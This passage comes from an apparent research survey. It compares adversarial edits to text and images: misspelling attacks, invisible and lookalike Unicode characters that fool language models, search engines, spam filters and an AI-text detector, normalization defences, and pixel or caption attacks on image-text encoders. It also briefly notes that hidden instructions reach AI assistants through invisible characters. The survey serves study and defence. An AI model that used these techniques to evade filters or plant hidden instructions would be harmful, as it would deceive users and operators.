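| Subject of a news article | 98.5 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 100 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 97.7 | 1.9 | 9.2 |
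| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 97.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Whether a film review is positive | 100 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A faster version tries characters at only one position. Against Llama 2, a much larger language model, it succeeded on 94% to 97% of texts, with fewer than three character changes on average. BERT and Llama 2 process text as tokens rather than single characters. A misspelling can replace one familiar token with several unfamiliar fragments, so a change that looks tiny to a reader may be large for the model.

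A variant of Charmer searches over mixtures using projected gradient steps. It was faster than testing a limited number of real edits, but its success rate was lower on all five tasks, with the largest drop from 97.0% to 72.6%. The best mixture always scores at least as well as the best real text, but the real text closest to that mixture may score much worse.

Charmer needs the model's scores but not its parameters, which suggests that discreteness can help a black-box attacker. The attacker can try a finite list of edits to a text, and a single edit may have a large effect. But Zhang and colleagues' gradient-free attack on images rarely succeeded. The two tasks were too different to show that text is easier to attack without gradients, but the results weaken the assumption that it must be harder.

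A spelling corrector is an effective defence only if the attacker's edits are restricted. Earlier tests of such defences assumed that attackers would leave the first and last letters of each word alone and use only lowercase English letters, among other restrictions. Under those rules, one defence, which gives similar spellings the same code, cut Charmer's success rate to less than 1%. When the attacker could also use other characters, the success rate rose to 98%. The defence also reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.4% to 83.9%. Training the model on Charmer's edits reduced the success rate of single-character attacks from 64% to 20%, but left the model just as vulnerable to word replacement.

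Transfer was a greater obstacle. Edits computed on one model succeeded on another at most 55% of the time, and less than 10% of the time on news articles. An attacker who can't query the target search system may therefore do much worse than the results in the table.

Changing a label is also easier than winning a place in search results. To change how a model classifies a film review, an attacker only has to push the text across the boundary between positive and negative, in whatever direction is easiest. A seller has to bring a description closer to a particular query than the competing items are, and misspelling "bike" may well move it further away. HotFlip's rule still applies, with similarity to the query as the score, but the seller will probably need to change more than one or two characters and may have to append a whole string, as Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker does.

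## Text edits that change the encoding but not the display

The text edits described so far all change something on the screen, even if it is only one letter. But a computer stores each character as a number, under a standard called Unicode, and uses a font to draw its shape. Different sequences of numbers can produce the same shapes, so an attacker can change the text that a model receives without changing what readers see. These edits are the strongest exception to the claim that images have more imperceptible adversarial edits than text.

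### Many stored strings for one displayed word

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, sort these edits into four kinds:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. Most exist for formatting, for example to mark where a long word may break across two lines.
- Lookalike characters, or homoglyphs, have the same or nearly the same shape. The Latin and Cyrillic alphabets both have a letter that looks like "a", and Unicode gives the two letters different numbers.
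- Reordering characters change the direction of display, which Unicode allows because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. An attacker can store a word backwards and add an instruction to display it in reverse, so that it looks normal.
- Deletion characters, such as backspace, remove a neighbouring character from the display but leave it in the stored text.

If each letter of "bike" has one lookalike, and an attacker can put one of three invisible characters, or none, in each of the three gaps between letters, then 2⁴ × 4³ = 1,024 stored strings all display as "bike". A keyword index that does no cleaning treats each string as a separate term, so a shopper who types "bike" won't find an advertisement that contains the word only in one of the other 1,023 forms.

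Language models have a similar problem. Like a misspelling, an unusual character can break a familiar token into fragments. It can also cause the token to be replaced with a placeholder that the model uses for text outside its vocabulary.

Whether people can see such an edit depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It found 130 that were invisible in all three, but warned that some might be visible in other programs. How closely a lookalike character resembles the original depends on the font, and deletion characters leave visible marks in most web browsers.

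### Fooling language models without a visible change

Criminals used these edits before researchers studied them closely. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put invisible characters inside malicious web addresses to get them past Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

Boucher and colleagues tested all four kinds of edit on five open models and three commercial services, for tasks such as translation and detecting abusive language. Their black-box attack made up to five edits to each text. It chose them by evolutionary search, with 32 sets of edits for each text and at most ten rounds, which takes about 350 runs of the model.

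IBM's detector of abusive language performed up to 75% worse on 250 abusive sentences, and each attack took 18 seconds on average. In one example, the detector's estimated probability that an insult was abusive fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Edits computed for Google's translation service also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa.

The attacker could also steer a model towards a chosen answer. One model had to decide whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. After five edits, it gave the attacker's chosen label up to 80.0% of the time, compared with about 33% for unaltered text. The rate was still 79.6% when the attacker could see only the model's label and not its probabilities. On the same task, ten invisible edits were about as effective as five earlier methods that make visible changes.

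Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, probably because those models discard them. This suggests that simple text cleaning can stop some attacks. Boucher and colleagues judged visibility from the shapes of characters in one common font, so their results don't include a detection rate like those in the reader surveys.

### Hiding and surfacing web pages

In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) tested these edits on Google, Bing and Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine. They copied articles from Simple Wikipedia and made one unaltered and seven altered versions of each. They used all 224,219 articles for Elasticsearch, but only 100 for Google and Bing because those engines had to find the copies on a public website. Even after a year, Google had not indexed all the pages.

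They calculated three scores. The disruption score measures how much an altered query changes the results. If S(x) is the set of results for an ordinary query and S(x′) is the set for the altered query, then

disruption = 1 − |S(x) ∩ S(x′)| / |S(x)|

If an ordinary query returns ten pages and the altered query returns only three of them, the disruption is 0.7, because seven of the ten are missing. The hiding score is the share of altered pages missing from the first page of results when someone searches for the ordinary title. The surfacing score is the share of altered pages that appear on the first page when someone searches for the title with the same alteration.

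Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, gives the following hiding and surfacing scores, shown here as percentages:

| Edit | Google: hidden | Google: surfaced | Bing: hidden | Bing: surfaced | Elasticsearch: hidden | Elasticsearch: surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39 | 2 | 98 | 1 | 98 |
| Zero-width space | 100 | 45 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 0 |
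| Zero-width non-joiner | 1 | 45 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 99 |
| Zero-width joiner | 2 | 34 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 99 |
| Lookalikes | 100 | 97 | 100 | 71 | 100 | 99 |
| Reordering | 100 | 98 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Backspace | 100 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 99 |
| Delete | 96 | 18 | 71 | 57 | 100 | 99 |

In the hiding experiments, each search covered only pages with one kind of alteration, so the target page never competed with unaltered pages. It was still usually missing from the results. Hiding it also didn't require searching for an effective edit, since the experimenters applied the same simple alteration throughout each page.

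Google undid two of the edits, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, and almost always found pages that contained them. In the 2021 study, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same words with 250 joiners returned none, so Google seems to have changed how it handles joiners after the researchers reported the problem. Bing and Elasticsearch showed little sign of undoing any of the edits during indexing.

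The surfacing scores are harder to interpret. Google showed even the unaltered page only 39% of the time. Boucher and colleagues suspect that it treated this page and the versions with joiners or non-joiners as duplicates and picked one at random, so each would appear about a third of the time, roughly as in the table. They also suggest that Elasticsearch ignores zero-width spaces in queries, which would explain its score of 0. But when they put a random number of these spaces in article titles, the pages surfaced 99% of the time, so this explanation seems incomplete.

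Some of the edits may have been perceptible, because the experimenters chose lookalikes at random and some didn't match the original letters closely. When they chose better matches by hand, the results on Elasticsearch were the same, but they didn't repeat this test on Google or Bing.

The surfacing searches covered only the experimental website, so they don't show that an altered page would outrank pages from the rest of the web. In a separate test on the open web, the experimenters put nine edits into each of 100 questions. Reordering changed 99% of Google's results, lookalikes changed 77%, and joiners changed 2%. On Bing, every kind of edit changed at least 61% of results. Reordering and lookalikes also changed at least 93% of the sources cited by Bing's chatbot and by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

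### Why surfacing needs an altered query

An altered page appears in search results because the query contains the same alteration and few other pages do. The Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode* illustrates the attack with a salesman who promotes a bogus drug on social media. He changes the encoding of one character in the drug's name, both in his post and on his own websites. Someone who copies the name into a search engine sees mostly his pages, while someone who types it sees the usual medical sources.

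This can help a disinformation campaign, which needs only some of its readers to copy the name or click a link that runs the search. It doesn't help the seller in the earlier examples, whose customers type "red bicycle" themselves. If the seller alters those words in an advertisement, the advertisement becomes harder to find.

Hiding works with ordinary queries and suits a different attacker, such as the pirate who wants a copied boxing match to go unrecognized. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a dishonest company could use it to hide bad news in its financial filings from analysts' search tools. In the later study, Grammarly's plagiarism checker failed to recognize any of 50 well-known quotations after the experimenters altered their encoding.

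An encoding edit might still raise an item's rank for an ordinary query. Deletion characters can add whole words to the stored text without displaying them, but the marks they leave in browsers would reveal many attempts. If the search uses an embedding index, an attacker could try many invisible edits and keep those that bring the text closer to the query. The 80% success rate at producing chosen labels suggests that invisible edits can push a model toward a chosen output, though a ranking is harder to control than a label.

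*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used encoding edits against a system that checks claims against written evidence. The edits often affected names and main verbs, which connect the evidence to the claim. They also disrupted evidence retrieval, again by making relevant text harder to find rather than making irrelevant text easier to find.

### Converting text to a standard form

The operator of a search system can convert differently encoded versions of the same text to one standard form, both when indexing and when handling queries. Unicode defines procedures for this, called normalization. *Data interference* (2025) explains that they rely on two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers strings that should always look and behave the same, such as "é" stored as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers characters that have the same abstract meaning but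 look or behave differently, such as ordinary and extra-wide letters.

Normalization alone doesn't stop these attacks. It keeps the Latin and Cyrillic "a" separate because they are different letters, and it leaves zero-width spaces in place. The operator also has to remove invisible characters, put reordered text into display order, apply any deletion characters, and replace lookalikes with common characters. Boucher and colleagues recommend this cleaning for search engines. They also suggest showing a warning in the search box when a query contains suspicious characters, which would help someone who has pasted an altered name.

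Cleaning does no harm to most legitimate text, with some exceptions. Persian writers use the non-joiner inside many words to keep letters apart, and some emoji, such as family emoji, consist of several simpler emoji linked by joiners. Hebrew and Arabic text sometimes needs direction characters. Compatibility normalization also turns "10²" into "102". A search system can leave the displayed text intact by cleaning only the copy it uses for ranking, but it may still sometimes treat two different words or symbols as the same.

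Lookalikes are the hardest to clean. People often use two languages in a sentence but rarely mix two alphabets within a word, so Boucher suggests converting each mixed word to its main alphabet. This misses lookalikes within one alphabet, such as a small "l" and a capital "I" in some fonts, and words written entirely in the wrong alphabet. The operator can't convert every Cyrillic lookalike to Latin, because that would turn the Russian word for "litter" into the English word "cop".

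A more general remedy is to draw the text as an image and read it back with character-recognition software. The operator draws the image in a font of their choice, so the attacker can't tamper with it. Boucher and colleagues tried this on 500 altered sentences for each kind of edit. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalikes. But the software sometimes misread unaltered text, which lowered the translation model's quality score by 6.2%. Direct cleaning would probably suit a large search index better because it needs much less computing and doesn't introduce reading errors.

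### Why pixels have no standard form

Cleaning text works because Unicode and the rules for displaying it specify which characters are invisible and in what order the others appear. A program can use these rules to find strings that look identical and replace them with a single version. This discards only information the reader could not see, except in the special cases above.

Two pictures with different pixel values are displayed differently, though the difference may be too faint for people to notice. In a busy texture, brightness 100 looks like 101, and 101 looks like 102, but enough such steps lead from black to white. A program that gave every pair of similar-looking values the same standard value would therefore have to give all values the same one, which would erase the picture.

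Suppose an operator rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 103 and 105 look almost the same, but they become 96 and 112, so an attacker who changes the original by 2 changes the rounded image by 16. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can push nearly every value to or past a boundary between two multiples. Rounding to more widely spaced values leaves more pixels too far from a boundary for the attacker to push them there, but it also removes detail that the encoder needs to tell products apart.

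Drawing text as an image and reading it back works because the software has to recover only a short list of letters, and a photograph has no such list. The operator could have a model describe each photo and index the description, but this would lose much of what makes image search useful, and an attacker could aim the edit at that model. Recompressing a photo removes some faint patterns but doesn't guarantee that two similar-looking photos will come out the same.

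Boucher suggests that adversarial text may be easier to defend against than adversarial images because text is discrete. This seems right for invisible characters, reordering and deletion, where a program can determine exactly what the reader sees. Lookalike characters are more like pixel changes, because two shapes can match more or less closely, depending on the font. Cleaning also does nothing about ordinary synonyms or rephrased sentences, which appear in unaltered text as well as altered text.

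### Whether these edits still work

Many systems still don't clean their text. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) first checked which edits survive being sent between phones. They sent ten messages for each kind of edit to an Android phone and an iPhone, as ordinary text messages and over RCS, the newer messaging standard. Messages with invisible characters or lookalikes arrived intact and displayed normally. The sender's messaging app corrupted the reordering characters, so reordering wouldn't work in practice.

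They then altered spam messages and tested three phone apps that filter spam. The figures are the percentage of spam that each app caught:

| App | Unaltered | Invisible characters | Lookalikes | Extra letter in spam keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 62.7 |
| SMS Shield | 78.5 | 45.2 | 42.7 | 66.7 |
| VeroSMS | 79.3 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 68.4 |

The invisible edits lowered the catch rates more than the misspellings in the last column did. But a visible space inside each keyword was nearly as effective as the invisible edits, reducing the catch rates to between 47.3% and 54.8%. Hiding the edit therefore helps a spammer only a little if the spammer doesn't mind readers seeing it.

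Results for open models varied more. One caught 99.7% of unaltered spam but only 17.6% when the messages contained either invisible characters or lookalikes. Another still caught 91.3% with invisible characters but only 31.9% with lookalikes. Salman and colleagues also trained models on altered messages, which helped against edits similar to those in the training data but left a large weakness to lookalikes, so such training isn't a reliable substitute for cleaning the text.

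*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found the same weakness in a detector of AI-written text. Replacing 20% of the characters with lookalikes, about 60 per text, cut its detection rate from 100% to 59%. Replacing more had almost no further effect. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) examines a different threat, in which invisible characters on a web page can carry hidden instructions to an AI assistant that reads it. An attacker who does this is trying to control the assistant, not the search ranking.

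These newer experiments tested filters and detectors, not search engines, and Google and Bing may have improved their text cleaning since 2023. The detector and several of the spam models belong to the same family of language models as many text embedders, so an embedder that receives uncleaned text is probably vulnerable too, although an altered item would most likely drop in the rankings.

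## Comparing image and text edits on the same model

Images might be easier to attack than text because gradients make good pixel edits easy to find, or because a photograph can be changed in more ways that people overlook. The reason matters to anyone who runs a search system, because faster computers and better methods would help a text attacker only if suitable edits exist.

### Counting the choices

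With a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in a small photo can take 17 levels. Information theory measures choices like these in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible versions. The photo offers

150,528 × log₂(17) ≈ 615,000 bits

Now take a passage in which the attacker may replace 20 words, each with any of ten synonyms. Counting the original word, each position has 11 options, so the passage offers

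20 × log₂(11) ≈ 69 bits

The photo therefore has almost 9,000 times as many bits. This assumes that every value can move eight steps both up and down. A pure white value can only go down, which leaves nine levels instead of 17, so a product photo on a white background has somewhat fewer bits. The count also includes many edits that viewers would notice. Limiting edits to 2/255 makes them much harder to see and leaves five levels per value, or about 350,000 bits.

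The text figure is too generous because it assumes that any synonym can appear alongside any other. However, an attacker may not be limited to synonyms. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess many letters from those before them, so a free choice among all fluent 500-character descriptions might offer around 500 bits. Putting one of three invisible characters, or none, in each of the 499 gaps between characters adds another 998 bits, though an operator who cleans the text removes all the invisible characters.

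A text attacker may still have a good edit even when the number of bits is small. With 69 bits, the passage has about 7 × 10²⁰ versions. If only one in a trillion ranked well enough, more than 600 million would still work, and the difficulty would be finding one. By contrast, a 12-word caption with ten synonyms per word has only 121 versions if the attacker may replace at most one word. A computer can try them all in seconds, and if none works, a better search method won't help.

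### Controlling a language model with numbers or tokens

Fort compared continuous and discrete attacks on language models. In the continuous attack, he directly changed a token's activations, the numbers that the model looks up for it. In the discrete attack, he could only replace tokens. In both, he tried to make the model continue a text with an exact sequence of tokens. The texts and target sequences were random tokens that made no sense to a reader.

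For the activation attack, Fort took 300 gradient steps and measured the longest sequence that he could force half the time. Its length grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations he controlled:

longest target = κ × number of controlled tokens

For a model with 70 million parameters, κ was about 24, so controlling one output token took about 1/24 of one input token's activations. Across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, κ ranged from 24 to 128 and depended more on the number of activations per token than on the model's total size. Fort's theory predicts that controlling half of each token's activations halves the length of the target, and that requiring one edit to work on two texts at once does the same. Tests on a model with 1.4 billion parameters fitted both predictions.

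Fort tried the token attack only on the 70-million-parameter model. At each position in turn, he tested all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and kept the best. He needed to change about eight input tokens to control one output token, so changing a token's activations gave about 200 times as much control as changing the token itself.

Most of this difference disappears when compared per bit. The model has 512 activations per token, each stored in 16 bits, or 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits per token. Choosing one token from the vocabulary takes only 15.6 bits. (The paper gives the number of possible activation values for one token as 2²⁰⁴⁸, but it should be 2⁸¹⁹². The paper uses the correct figure in its later calculations.)

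| | Tokens | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per input token | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens controlled per input token | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits needed to control one output bit | 8.3 | 21.7 |

Fort writes in his introduction that the two attacks are within a factor of two of each other, but in his results they differ by a factor of 2.6. The token attack is more efficient, which Fort attributes to the model's training on tokens. He sees the rough similarity as support for his view that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between input and output dimensions.

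One bit of token choice gave more control than one bit of activation, even though Fort used only a simple greedy search to choose the tokens. It should have given much less if the text attacker's main problem were searching among separate symbols. This suggests that token attacks are weaker mainly because they have fewer choices.

The exact ratio is less reliable. A better search might have found stronger token sequences, which would make tokens look even more efficient. But models may not use all 16 bits of each activation, and if only about six mattered, the two attacks would be equally efficient. The number of activation bits needed to control one output bit also varied between models, from 15 to 49.

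The experiment is weak evidence about edits that people overlook, because Fort put no limit on the size of the activation changes and let his token attacker use gibberish. Replacing a word with a synonym probably affects a model less than replacing it with an arbitrary token, so an attacker limited to synonyms may have less control than one who can choose any token, even if both have 69 bits of choice. Small pixel changes are also much more restricted than unlimited changes to activations. Fort warns that attackers could exploit models that insert image embeddings among their text activations, but someone who uploads a photo can influence those activations only through the image encoder. The models he tested were also small by current standards, and they generated text instead of ranking search results.

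### Altering the photo, the caption or both

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, attacked models that match photos with captions. They changed each pixel value by at most 2/255, using ten steps of PGD. They replaced at most one token in each caption, using BERT-Attack, a word-replacement method, with a list of ten candidates. The photos and captions came from two public collections, Flickr30K and MSCOCO, with test sets of 1,000 and 5,000 photos and about five captions per photo.

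The attacks tried to separate each photo from its captions, and they succeeded when the correct match lost its place in the results. This is closer to the boxing pirate's goal than to the teapot seller's. Hiding an item is probably easier than promoting one because the edit can move it in any direction away from the query, just as an attack that only has to change a label can produce any wrong label.

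One of the models was ALBEF, which first compares embeddings to find likely matches, then ranks those with another encoder that processes the image and caption together. Zhang, Yi and Sang attacked several of its internal outputs. When the image was the query, image edits on Flickr30K scored between 20.5% and 60.0%, and caption edits between 7.3% and 13.7%. On MSCOCO, image edits scored between 23.5% and 58.4%, and caption edits between 15.0% and 26.8%, so an image attack on one output could score lower than a caption attack on another.

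Editing both the image and the text worked better than editing either alone, but two edits computed separately can partly cancel each other. Zhang, Yi and Sang therefore proposed Co-Attack, which coordinates the edits. It chooses the replacement word first, because text is harder to optimize, then computes a pixel edit that takes the altered caption into account. Against a version of CLIP on Flickr30K, this raised the score from 64.0% to 73.8% when the photo was the query.

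These percentages are probably drops in accuracy rather than shares of all searches. Co-Attack scored 32.3% for first place and 64.7% for the top ten against CLIP on MSCOCO, with captions as queries. If these were shares of failed searches, the top-ten score could not be higher, because any photo that drops out of the top ten also loses first place. A drop in accuracy could be smaller for first place if CLIP rarely ranked the right photo first before the attack, since it would have had little accuracy to lose.

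*Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reran these attacks with the same budgets on four models. It added TCL, which shares ALBEF's design but was trained differently, and used two versions of CLIP, one with a transformer image encoder and one with an older convolutional network. The paper's own method, SGA, computes a pixel edit that works at five image sizes and against about five captions at once. The figures below are white-box success rates on Flickr30K, in percent, where success means keeping the right photo out of first place when the caption is the query.

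| Model | Photo only | Caption only | Both, separately | Co-Attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 58.7 | 27.5 | 74.0 | 83.9 | 97.3 |
| TCL | 79.5 | 29.2 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 98.8 |
| CLIP, transformer | 78.6 | 39.1 | 86.8 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| CLIP, convolutional | 92.3 | 40.1 | 95.4 | 96.9 | 99.5 |

Photo edits succeeded at least twice as often as caption edits on every model, and did more damage when they succeeded. On ALBEF, photo edits pushed the right photo out of the top ten in 39.0% of searches, compared with 11.0% for caption edits, so a searcher who looks at ten results would still find the right photo after most caption edits.

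The gap was wider when the photo was the query. On ALBEF, photo edits succeeded 52.5% of the time and caption edits only 11.6%. Each photo has several correct captions, and the caption attack fails if any of them still ranks first, which may partly explain the wider gap.

Search difficulty can hardly explain these gaps, because replacing only one word in a caption leaves so few versions to search. In most cases, the list probably contained no word that would have worked. BERT-Attack may have missed some words that would have worked, since it looked for the word that changed the caption's embedding most, which isn't always the word that harms its ranking most. But the one-word limit seems to be the main obstacle.

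### When the attacker has to guess the model

Caption edits worked better than photo edits when the attacker computed them on one model and used them on another. Lu and colleagues found this in all 12 pairings of their four models, on both datasets, whether the query was a photo or a caption.

*HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that transfers better between models under the same budgets. The attack tries every allowed replacement for every word in the caption and keeps the one that makes the caption least similar to the photo. It then computes a pixel edit that moves the photo away from its own captions and towards those of other photos. With full access to the model, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on Flickr30K. On other models, its success rate ranged from 20.8% to 89.3%, depending on the models, the dataset and whether the query was a photo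 or a caption.

Some of the transfer results on Flickr30K, in percent and with captions as queries, are as follows:

| Computed on → used on | Photo only | Caption only | Both, separately | SGA | HQA-VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 6.8 | 28.1 | 33.0 | 55.3 | 77.6 |
| ALBEF → CLIP, transformer | 13.2 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 44.2 | 62.1 |
| CLIP, transformer → ALBEF | 4.9 | 22.6 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 42.0 |
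| CLIP, transformer → CLIP, convolutional | 8.4 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 47.8 | 77.2 |

In the older attacks, adding photo edits to caption edits helped very little when the two models had different designs. With photos as queries, caption edits computed on CLIP's transformer version succeeded on ALBEF 9.59% of the time, and adding photo edits did not change the rate. Lu and colleagues had to resize photos when moving them between CLIP and the other models, which may have blurred the edits. But photo edits transferred only 6.8% of the time even between ALBEF and TCL, which have the same design and accept photos of the same size.

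Caption edits computed on ALBEF succeeded 43.2% of the time on CLIP but only 27.5% on ALBEF itself. If they exploited a weakness peculiar to ALBEF, they should have worked best there. Many of them may simply have changed what the caption says. If "a man on a red bicycle" becomes "a man on a red horse", the caption no longer describes the photo, and any good model should rank the match lower. Because the lower ranking is correct, the edit isn't adversarial. CLIP may also have ranked some photos first by only a narrow margin, which would make them easier to displace. The higher success rate on CLIP therefore doesn't show that text is the better medium for a black-box attacker.

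Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about BERT-Attack, whose suggested words can fit a sentence but reverse its meaning, so they choose replacements from a set of word embeddings built to keep synonyms close together and opposites apart. For words missing from that set, they still use BERT-Attack's suggestions. Replacing a random word in each caption and counting how often the match fails anyway would be one way to measure the problem.

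A pixel edit of 2/255 doesn't change what a photo shows, so if it changes the model's result, the model has made a real error. The newer attacks suggest that such errors can transfer more often than the photo-only figures imply. But the SGA and HQA-VLAttack figures in the tables come from changing the photo and the caption together, and a seller who uploads a photo doesn't control the shopper's query. Liu and colleagues' definition of success also assumes that every photo and caption in the collection is altered, while a seller can alter only their own item.

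### Matching a pixel budget to a word budget

The pixel budget in these experiments limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, while the one-word budget limits the number but not the size, apart from any rule about synonyms. The closest image equivalent of a one-word budget would let the attacker repaint one small patch in any colours. The closest text equivalent of a pixel budget would let the attacker replace every word, but only with a very close synonym.

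The strength of a one-word budget also depends on the text's length. Replacing one word changes about 8% of a 12-word caption but only 1% of a 100-word product description. A seller with a long description would have little reason to change only one word.

Giving both attackers the same number of bits wouldn't make the comparison fair either, because bits measure how many versions an attacker can choose from, not how many of those versions people would accept as normal. With pixel changes limited to 2/255, a small photo offers 350,000 bits. At one bit per character, a text attacker would need to write something as long as a short novel to match that. A photo attacker with only the 121 options of a one-word caption edit would have to choose from a short list of prepared pictures.

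A fair comparison would use image and text edits that people notice equally often, but none of these three experiments did so. Lu and colleagues print a few altered photos as evidence that the changes are hard to see, and Liu and colleagues state that their work involved no human participants. In the detection studies described earlier, people missed most pixel edits this faint but were suspicious of most reviews altered by BERT-Attack, which suggests that the limit on image edits was stricter. But those reviews were often longer than captions and could contain more than one replaced word, so readers would probably notice fewer of the caption edits.

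To run the fair test, an experimenter could take product listings with both a photo and a description, and a model that embeds both. They would alter the photos by different amounts, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and the descriptions by anything from one synonym to a complete rewrite. They would then show people ordinary search results, without the originals, and ask which listings look wrong and whether each description still matches the product. If, for example, people flag 3% of unaltered listings, but 8% of those with photos altered at 4/255 and 8% of those with two rephrased sentences, the experimenter should compare the attacks at those two strengths.

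Both attackers would also need the same queries, competing items, access to the model and computing time. Each should be able to use the best methods for their medium, including rephrasing text and hiding pixel changes in textured areas of photos. An edit that makes the listing inaccurate should count as a failure even if nobody notices it.

The answer could still depend on the layout of the results page. If the page shows a thumbnail and only the first line of each description, people will miss more pixel changes, but they also won't see text edits below that line.

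## Testing an image-text index with imperceptible edits

The teapot seller's altered photo has to outrank the correct results for a query unrelated to teapots. An attacker with the encoder's parameters can often do this with small pixel changes, but success varies widely between encoders and kinds of query.

### Matching a picture to a chosen phrase

The simplest version of the task has one picture and one target text. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures, and assigned each one a wrong label at random, in the form "A photo of a teapot". They then used PGD to raise the similarity between the photo and that phrase. An edit succeeded if the phrase became the photo's closest match among all the labels. These are the results for ImageBind, an encoder that places pictures,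 text, sound and three other kinds of input in one embedding space:

| Budget | Chosen phrase is the closest match (%) | Average similarity to the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1/255 | 93 | 0.57 |
| 4/255 | 100 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 16/255 | 100 | 0.96 |

Unaltered photos had an average similarity of 0.29 to their correct labels. Changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step gave a photo about twice that similarity to a wrong phrase. Viewers almost always missed changes of this size in the test with bird photographs described earlier, so these edits were very probably imperceptible.

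The experiment ranked phrases for each picture, whereas a shop ranks pictures for each phrase. A photo with a similarity of 0.57 would probably rank first there too, since genuine matches score around 0.29. The edit also has to survive the upload. When the experimenters compressed altered pictures as JPEG files before embedding them, the success rate fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP, a similar encoder. When they included an approximation of JPEG compression in the gradient calculation, new edits succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP, so compression is a weak defence once attackers expect it.

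The same method works on sounds. ImageBind wasn't trained on pairs of sounds and texts, and it matched unaltered sounds to their own captions only 13% of the time. With a budget of 0.05, 99% of altered sounds matched a caption of the attacker's choice, but with a budget of 0.005 only 1% did. For AudioCLIP, 90% did at 0.005. ImageBind receives a chart of the sound's frequencies over time and AudioCLIP receives the sound wave, so equal budgets don't mean equally audible edits.

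### One picture for thousands of queries

A hub is much more ambitious, since one picture has to match thousands of different texts. Zhang and colleagues made hubs with the method described earlier, aiming PGD at the average, or centre, of a sample of query embeddings. If E(q) is the embedding of query q, the centre of N queries is

c = (1/N) × Σ E(q) / ‖E(q)‖

The main experiment used 5,000 photos and 25,000 captions from MS COCO. Zhang and colleagues picked 100 captions at random, computed their centre, altered one photo to bring it closer to that centre, and added the altered photo, called a hub, to the index. They then searched with all 25,000 captions. The figures are averages over 100 hubs on ImageBind.

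| Budget | Hub ranks first (%) | Hub is in the first ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 62.8 | 96.4 |
| 16/255 | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| 32/255 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| 64/255 | 91.5 | 99.5 |

At 16/255, the hub ranked first for 21,136 captions. The most successful unaltered photo ranked first for 102.

The attack mostly put one irrelevant picture, a hub, at the top of the results and changed little below it. The right photo ranked first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% after it, but it was in the top ten almost as often (81.0% before, 79.8% after).

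A sample of 100 captions was enough, and larger samples added little. The choice of target mattered more, and the hub ranked first for only 11.8% of captions when the attackers aimed at the most central real caption instead of the calculated centre. The attackers also needed queries similar to those people would type. Hubs computed from descriptions of videos ranked first for 35.8% of MS COCO's captions, compared with 10.6% for descriptions of sounds and 4.8% for descriptions of birds.

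It is unclear whether people would notice these hubs. Zhang and colleagues consider 16/255 a good balance between success and imperceptibility, but they rely on the pixel budget and report no test with viewers. Detection rates at 8/255, the smallest budget in the table, varied widely in the studies described earlier. Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered success by 22 percentage points, so a hub with changes too faint for nearly anyone to notice would probably be retrieved in fewer searches, though it might still be retrieved in far more than any unaltered photo.

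The index was also small. A shop with a million photos would have more good matches for each query, and a hub would have to outrank all of them.

### Why a hub can outrank the right photo

Encoders such as ImageBind tend to place texts in one region of the embedding space and pictures in another, which researchers call the modality gap. Zhang and colleagues measured it on ImageBind:

| Pair | Average similarity |
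|---|---|
| A random picture and a random text | 0.014 |
| Two random texts | 0.219 |
| Two random pictures | 0.292 |
| A photo and its own caption | 0.311 |
| A hub and a caption | 0.392 |
| The centre of the captions and a caption | 0.454 |

A photo is hardly more similar to its own caption than to a random photo. This doesn't harm ordinary text-to-image search, because all the photos are on the same side of the gap between image and text embeddings, and the right one still scores highest. But an attacker can give one photo an advantage over all the others by moving its embedding into the region where the text embeddings lie. The photo edited this way, called the hub, had an average similarity of 0.392 to unrelated captions, while the right photos averaged only 0.311 to their own captions.

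The position of the centre explains how one picture can be close to so many texts. If all the query embeddings have length 1, the average similarity between the centre and the queries equals the length of c. The square of that length is the average similarity between pairs of queries, so

average similarity to the centre = √(average similarity between queries)

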